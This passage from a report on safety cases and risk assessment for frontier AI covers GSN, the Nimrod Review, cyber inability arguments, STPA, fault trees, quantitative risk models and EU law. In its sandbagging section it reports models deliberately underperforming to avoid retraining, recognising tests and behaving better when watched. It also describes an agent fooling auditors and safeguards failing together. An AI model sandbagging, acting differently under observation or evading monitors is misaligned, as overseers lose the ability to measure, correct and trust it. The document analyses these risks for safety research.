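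The strategy explains why the evidence matters. A test report shows only that commands stayed within five degrees during the test, and the safety case still needs an argument that this limit prevents a dive. A rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has fewer symbols but relies on the same links.

### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can also give false comfort. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

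The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE did not tell its customer how much was unfinished, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A lab that has released many models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

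In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". His complaints included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would focus on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

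### The cyber inability template

Frontier labs have often released models on the implicit argument that the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) spelled out this inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

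Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. They leave "unacceptable" as a matter of judgement because they do not think anyone can yet measure such risks reliably. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which experts can list and a developer can test for, and novel ones, which nobody has thought of yet. For novel attacks, the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and withdraw the model in an emergency.

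The next step is to break conventional attacks down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

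Testers can't let the model attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict performance in a real attack. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. Ideally, the testers also give the exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. The apprentices' score then becomes the limit.

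Finally, the developer measures performance in more than one way. Volunteers can attempt the tasks with the model's help, or the model can work as an agent with software tools, since an attacker might build such an agent. If the scores stay below the limit, the developer concludes that the model cannot give a non-expert the abilities of an apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence seems to support it. For example, the developer may want to release its model and so choose tasks the model does badly. Governments may also keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list could leave them out.

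### From failed tasks to low risk

The crucial step, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution, is to replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test. This works only if the test's tasks resemble real attacks and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it fits the opposite claim just as well. Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A harmless model would fail the tasks 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one only 5 percent. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability that it is dangerous:

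(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

If the testing is so poor that a dangerous model would fail half the time, the same failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20 percent to 11.6 percent.

Testers can miss a model's ability if they don't try hard enough to draw it out. If a model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work yields little. Even then, a hostile state may have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws. The developer can allow for this by lowering the limit on acceptable ability, but has to guess by how much.

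Small doubts also accumulate along the argument. The template's claims are true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest giving them probabilities in future. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Claims may not be independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining doubts on a worst-case basis. The simplest way is to add them. Ten doubts of 5 percent total 50 percent, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 50 percent however the claims are related.

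### Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

A model might do badly on a test because the testing was poor, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

A month later Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document about what would follow from a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, but only 34 percent when a high score would lead to retraining that removed its abilities. The researchers had planted the document, so the experiment shows that the model could deliberately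 underperform but not how often it would do so in ordinary tests.

Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. Given a random item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test higher 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

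This makes good results harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert behaviour. Such behaviour fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, a result Feakins and colleagues cite. But the experimenters also found that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. By September 2026, Astra could underperform without being detected when testers told it to.

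Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model suspected of sandbagging (hiding its abilities) on examples of correct solutions, because its performance should improve sharply if it was only pretending to be unable. They note that this may fail if the examples do not suit the model or if it does not apply them to new tasks. Their view that sandbagging matters less in a safety case limited to misuse is hard to accept now, because an attacker may draw out an ability that the model hid from the testers.

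Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems in their post for AISI, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* They say that nobody can yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier models.

### When the model has the ability

Even a sound inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause the harm in question. In 2024 AISI considered capability tests sufficient evidence of safety for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the abilities required. It expected safety cases for more capable models to need other kinds of evidence.

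Buhl and colleagues therefore build a margin into their sketch of a safety case. The margin allows for a year of improvement in prompts and tools, and for extra training that uses up to 10 percent of the original computing power. Beyond either limit, the developer has to write a new case. Such margins are hard to set, as Anthropic found with its sixfold one.

For cyberattacks, the argument no longer works at the frontier, since nobody could honestly use the template for a model with Astra's hacking abilities. The developer of such a model must instead argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to establish this reliably.

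### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind asks for a safety case only when the inability argument has failed. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. One covers models that could give people with low or medium resources significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Others cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

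When a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case showing that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. If it reaches none, Google considers the risk acceptable and does not require a safety case. Buhl and colleagues had argued that a safety case should also justify the thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough. Google leaves out that argument for models below its thresholds.

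Version 3.1 also adds lower "tracked" levels, which call for a risk assessment but no safety case. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Such a model might also hide its abilities in tests for the other levels, so the tests would be least reliable for a model that Google can release without a safety case.

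In their safety case, staff can use evidence about the strength of the safeguards, the size of the release and past incidents. They can also argue that Google's release adds little risk because a rival's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This may be true, but an aviation authority would not certify an unsafe aircraft just because a competitor was already selling one.

Google says only that an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI review, objects that Google does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. Google also does not commit to outside review of its safety cases.

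For misuse risks, Google needs this approval only for releases outside the company. For AI research abilities, it also needs approval for high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems. Further training requires no safety case. Once a model is in use, staff must send the same unnamed function any major change to the model's safety case.

No frontier lab seems to have published a full safety case for a model, and Google does not promise to publish its own. The framework refers to a partial one, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). In it, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model that fails 16 tests of stealth and situational awareness is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either skill. Anthropic's first sabotage report, which Bowman called a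 misalignment safety case, is a fuller example but also covers only one kind of risk.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers still use the term "safety case" but have lost much of the method. These researchers often cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no longer a reason to use safety cases for AI if researchers leave out the practices behind it.

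Their main criticism is that AI developers start the safety argument too late. An aircraft engine is safe because its makers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, the developer usually starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. By then the developer has missed the chance to, for instance, remove information about dangerous weapons from the training data.

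This describes the cyber template fairly well. Goemans and colleagues wrote it for release decisions, though they expected later safety cases to inform training decisions too. The AISI post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues gives an example in which engineers consult an evolving safety case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help stealing from a bank. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, proposes a separate case for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this separates stages that affect one another.

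The Hugging Face attack is a reason to start writing safety cases before release. An unreleased research model was behind most of the attack, and a safety case written at release would never have covered that model.

Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the cyber template. The claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence of monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency plan, with no argument that these would be enough. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that harm could spread faster than the developer can react, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A proper argument would have to compare how long it takes to detect an attack with how long the attack takes to do damage.

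A traditional safety case also rests on a long process of finding hazards and reducing their risks. Feakins and colleagues see little of this process behind AI safety cases, which tend to start from a few catastrophic threats. They cite Clymer and colleagues, who in 2024 defined catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Sycophancy can cause psychological harm but would rarely reach that threshold. Goemans and colleagues do include a claim that the developer has found all the major risks, and suggest supporting it with established hazard-analysis methods. But they place that claim outside the scope of their template, which leaves this work to the developer.

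The two sides also disagree about organisational culture. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. The York researchers think a safe organisation matters more when models are more capable and less transparent. The warning that was lost inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack supports their view.

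### An alternative for two hazards

Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it they place two hazardous events: the model has CBRN capabilities, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it hides goals its developers did not intend. For each event, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after release.

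The paper describes how developers can keep a model from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers first trace the model's ability to help to scientific material in its training data, and conclude that they cannot remove all of it. They next train the model on people's judgements of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Some of these requests will still get through, so developers add training in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers.

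The risk owner, who is responsible for the decision, then accepts the residual risk or pays for more safeguards. In Britain, the owner can usually stop adding safeguards when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The owner must also consider risks that the safeguards create, and someone has to accept those too. For example, training on human judgements can make a model more sycophantic.

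The same method is harder to apply to deceptive alignment, which Feakins and colleagues admit is less clearly defined. Their example of risk reduction is the fall in covert behaviour that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured, and they suggest that the developer may accept the remaining risk. But models can sometimes recognise the tests that produced these figures, so the remaining risk in real use could be higher. The York method would make clear who accepted the risk and on what evidence, but it would not improve that evidence.

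### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby approach the same problem by asking what the system is, how good it has to be, how that affects its development, and how much anyone should trust it.

They want developers to define the system broadly enough to include users, computing infrastructure and the delivery of updates. A lab that tests a model with one set of tools has not tested everything an attacker might build around it. They consider the acceptable level of risk a social and political question. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear power led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable, while frontier labs mostly make that decision themselves.

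Bloomfield and Rushby stress that developing highly critical systems requires different methods, because putting more effort into everyday ones is not enough. They consider red-teaming and similar methods weak, and want researchers to develop theories for inferring something useful, such as a limit on real attacks, from something measurable, such as a score on hacking exercises.

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter kind of safety case. The people writing the case record each doubt as a defeater, then either refute it or openly accept it as a residual risk. They may also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. The decision-maker should consider how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the decision could be reversed. Publishing a model's weights therefore needs a stronger case than offering access through a company's own servers, because the company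 cannot recall the copies.

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced these rules because they see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that labs can avoid this bias. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that writing a safety case makes researchers advocates for their model. He expects this pressure to be worse at a frontier lab because the company probably would not stop if it could not make a good case. He also doubts that companies will write serious cases about the risks that worry him most.

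Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects all the significant evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. The report would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write it. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases for much the same reason.

Greenblatt discusses an obvious objection, that the developer should have to prove its model is safe. Evidence will probably be scarce, and a company can avoid looking for bad news. Requiring the company to prove safety, rather than outsiders to prove danger, makes a lack of evidence a reason to stop instead of a reason to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on the developer, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and does not think public criticism of a bad case would be enough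 to make a company stop.

Buhl and colleagues would not accept a collection of evidence as a substitute for a safety case, because someone must still explain why the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases, and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. In the AISI post, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues propose that a red team review each case before it reaches the decision-maker and be able to send it back. This would help with the bias, as long as the team does not answer to the people who want the release.

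METR's review of Anthropic's August report partly supports Greenblatt's prediction, since the models stayed in use despite METR's criticism. However, METR's criticism of the reasoning could be so precise because Anthropic had set out its claims and arguments. Greenblatt himself suggests that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report and let outsiders criticise it. A lab can publish that criticism and keep its models in use, whereas a British nuclear operator does not get its licence if its safety case fails.

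## Hazard analysis and risk numbers applied to frontier models

A safety case can address only hazards that someone has identified. Feakins and colleagues found little evidence of a thorough search for hazards behind the safety cases proposed for frontier models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the labs' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Engineers in older industries have methods for finding hazards and for estimating how often they will cause harm. Researchers, mostly outside the labs, have begun to try both kinds of method on frontier models.

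### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when no part breaks, as in Waymo's school-bus case. The analyst asks who or what controls a system, what commands they give, and what they need to know to give the right ones. The method works for a lab's release decisions as well as for aircraft.

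The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that someone considers unacceptable. For a chatbot, one loss might be harm to people who follow its advice. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as "a model that gives dangerous medical advice is in public use". The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the lab must keep such a model out of public use.

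Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. A release committee tells engineers to ship an update or withdraw it, and the engineers change the model that the public uses. The committee gets feedback from safety testers, a monitoring system and users' complaints.

The analyst then takes each command and looks for four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example from a release decision |
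|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when it is needed | The committee does not withdraw an update after users report dangerous advice |
| Someone gives the command and it causes a hazard | The committee approves an update that failed a safety test |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The committee ships an update while a safety test is still running |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The committee limits the update to a few users for two days, too short a time for rare faults to appear |

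Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give the unsafe command. The committee might ship the update during the test because its screen shows no failures and nobody notices that only a third of the prompts have run. Or the testers might know the test is unfinished but have no power to delay the launch. The lab could address the first problem by marking unfinished tests clearly on the screen, and the second by letting the testers hold back an update. An engineer checking for broken parts would find neither problem, because the test and the screen both work as designed.

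OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack fits the same scheme. Nobody gave the command to stop the test after the June alert, and the July team did not know about the May warnings, which was a failure of feedback.

### What researchers found with STPA

Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that works inside a lab and might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius found several causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. Security staff might detect a leak but lack the authority to shut the agent down against the wishes of research leaders. The agent might persuade a human auditor that its work was harmless. A command to erase the agent's memory might fail because of a software bug, with nothing in place to check that it had worked.

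These gaps are plausible, and two of them concern people, whom a test of the model alone would not cover. But the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the gaps. The study also cannot show how many hazards STPA missed. Mylius cites somewhat better evidence from a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

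Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary lab built from real labs' public documents. One hazard was that the lab's safeguards no longer matched the abilities of the model its staff were using. One unsafe control action was an order to stop the model that came too late, because the warning sat in a queue or the lab's approval procedure was slow. In the public documents, they also found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment but none with the power to narrow it.

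Carlucci and colleagues could study only how labs say they work, so labs may have such a role without mentioning it. OpenAI has since said that it wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They did not rank their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would have required incident records that labs do not publish.

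### Fault trees and common causes

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s while working on the Minuteman missile. To build one, an engineer starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the event is that a chatbot helps a user plan an attack and the lab does not step in. The model's refusal training, a separate classifier and account monitoring must all fail for this to happen, so the engineer joins these failures with an AND gate.

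The classifier itself can fail in two ways. It may misread the request, or it may be switched off, as Anthropic's was for contractors' conversations. Either is enough, so the engineer joins them with an OR gate. If the classifier misreads 8 percent of such requests and is off 2 percent of the time, and the two are independent, its chance of failing is

1 − (0.92 × 0.98) ≈ 10%

Suppose the other two safeguards also fail 10 percent of the time. If all three fail independently, the AND gate gives

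0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three at once. The common cause then accounts for 1 percent of requests, and each safeguard fails separately on another 9 percent. The chance that all three fail becomes about

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.1%

All three safeguards are now about eleven times as likely to fail together. Adding a fourth with the same weakness would barely help, because the common cause would still defeat all four on 1 percent of requests. If the lab instead cut the share of failures due to the common cause from a tenth to a hundredth, the chance of all three failing would drop to about 0.2 percent.

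Safeguards at a lab can easily fail from a common cause. For example, if a lab builds its classifier and its monitoring system from the same model, a prompt in a rare language may confuse both. Carlucci and colleagues describe how management decisions can also be a common cause, acting more gradually. The same managers often set the rules for the AI agent, the engineers who use it, the code reviewers and the monitoring team. Under pressure to work faster, they grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards.

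An engineer can sometimes estimate from maintenance records what share of failures have a common cause. A lab has few such records, and an attacker will look for the prompt that defeats every safeguard. If all failures had the same cause, three safeguards would be no better than one, and the chance of failure would return to 10 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby think that using different kinds of components almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but that nobody can easily say by how much.

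### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has published the most detailed attempt to calculate the risk from frontier models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they multiply four quantities:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

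For example, if 50 criminal groups each made 40 attempts a year, succeeded 5 percent of the time and caused $500,000 of damage per success, they would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI let them make 50 percent more attempts and raised their success rate to 8 percent, the damage would rise to $120 million a year.

Murray and colleagues estimate each attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. They first estimate every quantity for attackers who get no real help from AI, using police reports, security companies' data and expert advice. They then ask how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty.

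Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range, then discussed the results and answered again. Each expert made about 50 such estimates. A computer program then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which gave a range for the total damage. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

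The model predicted that the AI available in late 2025 would increase the damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. It predicted a decrease for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' answers, which suggested that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers and also gave ranges that were too narrow.

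The researchers compared real and simulated experts on the small-business scenario. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the real experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, whose estimates could be checked only in this scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

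The study also assumed that defenders would not improve and that attackers could get around every safeguard. AI models have since advanced quickly. The best result in the study on Cybench, one of its two hacking tests, was 55 percent of tasks solved. By July 2026, the best models solved about 93 percent.

### Later estimates from 2026

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers a narrower threat, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw that lets a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They asked a small group of security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI gave a quarter of moderately skilled attackers this ability. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more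 in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and that of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. But GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so the respondents were guessing about abilities they had not yet seen.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn such estimates into a common threshold for all labs. They start by estimating that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This baseline is uncertain, since published figures run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*.

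Anterola and colleagues consider a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a lab would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow, which implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year. The researchers chose most of the values behind this figure themselves and present it as an illustration. They took the $1 billion limit from a California law that counts the damage from a single incident, whereas their calculation adds up the damage over a whole year.

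Their proposed threshold depends on performance in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. No model completed the attack before 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The lowest threshold applies once the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the interval they chose, one success is always enough, so the calculation adds little to a rule that any success meets the threshold. The number of attempts matters more, since a model that rarely succeeds may well fail all ten.

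For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number.

### Integrity levels and capability levels

An IEC 61508 integrity level states how much a safety function must reduce a risk. For functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the four levels are:

| Level | Required risk reduction | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
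|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a chemical tank would burst once every ten years without protection, and the operator may accept one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it needs safety integrity level 3.

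A lab's capability level describes what a model can do, not how much the safeguards linked to that level must reduce the risk. In both frontier labs and safety-critical industries, a higher level usually calls for stronger safeguards, but only the industries' safety engineers have a figure to check them against.

If the three safeguards in the fault tree failed independently, they would reduce the risk 1,000-fold, enough for level 2. With the common cause, they reduce it only about 93-fold, which is level 1. In the estimate from Anterola and colleagues, cutting attackers' use to 1.5 percent is a 67-fold reduction, or level 1. If cybercrime without AI cost $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion, the lab would need a 135-fold reduction, or level 2.

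### How much risk is tolerable

To set an integrity level, someone must first decide how often the harm can be allowed to happen. Aviation sets limits per flight hour, and American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives more general guidance in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable for a member of the public, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For a single accident that kills 50 people or more, it suggests an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

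Between the upper and lower limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the British test, it must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose better monitoring would cost a lab $12 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point, for an expected benefit of $10 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the monitoring, but the British test would require it because $12 million is not grossly more than $10 million.

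Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to have published a tolerable frequency for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of victims or the cost, but does not say how rare it must be. Anthropic asks for a strong argument rather than setting a frequency. Google DeepMind comes closest, because its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines the likelihood of harm with its size, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it.

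A lab could adopt an existing risk limit. If experts thought that an unprotected model would lead to an attack with 50 deaths once every 20 years, the HSE's limit would require making such attacks 250 times less frequent. The three safeguards would meet that limit if they failed independently, but not if the common cause could disable them together.

However, the HSE's limits may not suit AI. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people accept different risks from different technologies, and cite a judgement that deaths caused by driverless cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. They also warn that a small risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. A lab that chose its own limit would be deciding for people who bear the risk but don't share in the profits.

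### Whether the numbers help

Supporters of risk models often point to the nuclear industry. In 1975 American regulators published WASH-1400, the first systematic calculation of accident risks at nuclear reactors. It drew heavy criticism, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But as *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts, WASH-1400 had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that worried regulators most. The accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, began with such faults.

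Building a risk model can be useful even if its total risk estimate is wrong, because the author has to write down every assumption, and others can then challenge them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also notes that building one reveals missing evidence before anyone has calculated a result. Murray and colleagues add that a lab cannot know how much a safeguard reduces risk without ever estimating that risk.

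A commenter on SaferAI's post doubts that multiplying many small estimates gives a better answer than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. SaferAI treats the estimated quantities as independent, although more profitable attacks would attract more criminals and lead victims to spend more on defence. The commenter also thinks that agreement on narrow questions may hide disagreement about the overall risk. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that the model shows where they disagree. It concedes that combining the answers may lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions, and wants to try both methods.

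Intelligent attackers also make risk harder to estimate, because they adapt to safeguards. Suppose a criminal can use either of two methods, one that works 30 percent of the time and one that works 10 percent of the time. If a company reduces the success rate of the better method to 1 percent, a simple model predicts that successful attacks will fall by a factor of 30. But the criminal will switch to the other method, so they fall only by a factor of 3.

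An average can also mislead. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected loss, yet a society might recover easily from the first but not the second. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such rare disasters poorly.

The case for numerical risk estimates is strongest for common crimes such as ransomware, because police, insurers and security companies have records that can be used to check a risk model. SaferAI had not yet made that check when it published its post. Even for these crimes, the estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a release is safe.

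The case for using risk numbers is weakest for loss of control over an AI system. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no such catastrophe has happened, that researchers haven't agreed on the steps that would lead to one, and that tests of what models tend to do are still too crude to provide probabilities. SaferAI, one of whose researchers worked on that study, says it is taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

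## The law: who can stop an AI system from being released

Only a law can make a frontier lab meet a limit on risk that the lab didn't set itself. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose models and machine learning components in regulated products. A company needs a certificate before it can sell diagnostic software in Europe, but a lab can release a general-purpose model there without permission. The European Commission can have the model withdrawn later. American state laws mostly require labs to disclose what they do, but in June 2026 the federal government forced a lab to withdraw two models.

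### The route for a medical device

Under EU device law, software that helps doctors diagnose disease normally needs a certificate from a notified body before it can be sold. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved to check products. The brain-scan detector needs this outside check, so it also counts as a "high-risk" system under the AI Act and will have to meet a second set of requirements.

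These requirements cover risk management throughout the product's life, the quality of the data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is general. For instance, the detector must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no minimum sensitivity.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The company may use other methods, but must then prove that they are good enough.

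The notified body examines the detector's documentation and the company's quality system. If it refuses a certificate, the company cannot sell the detector anywhere in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices check the AI requirements too. They must apply for separate authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 and state which kinds of AI they want to assess. The official list of these kinds has separate codes for image processing, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents.

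The Act also contains a brief equivalent of the FDA's change plan. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its maker described in the documents for the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

### Later deadlines for high-risk systems

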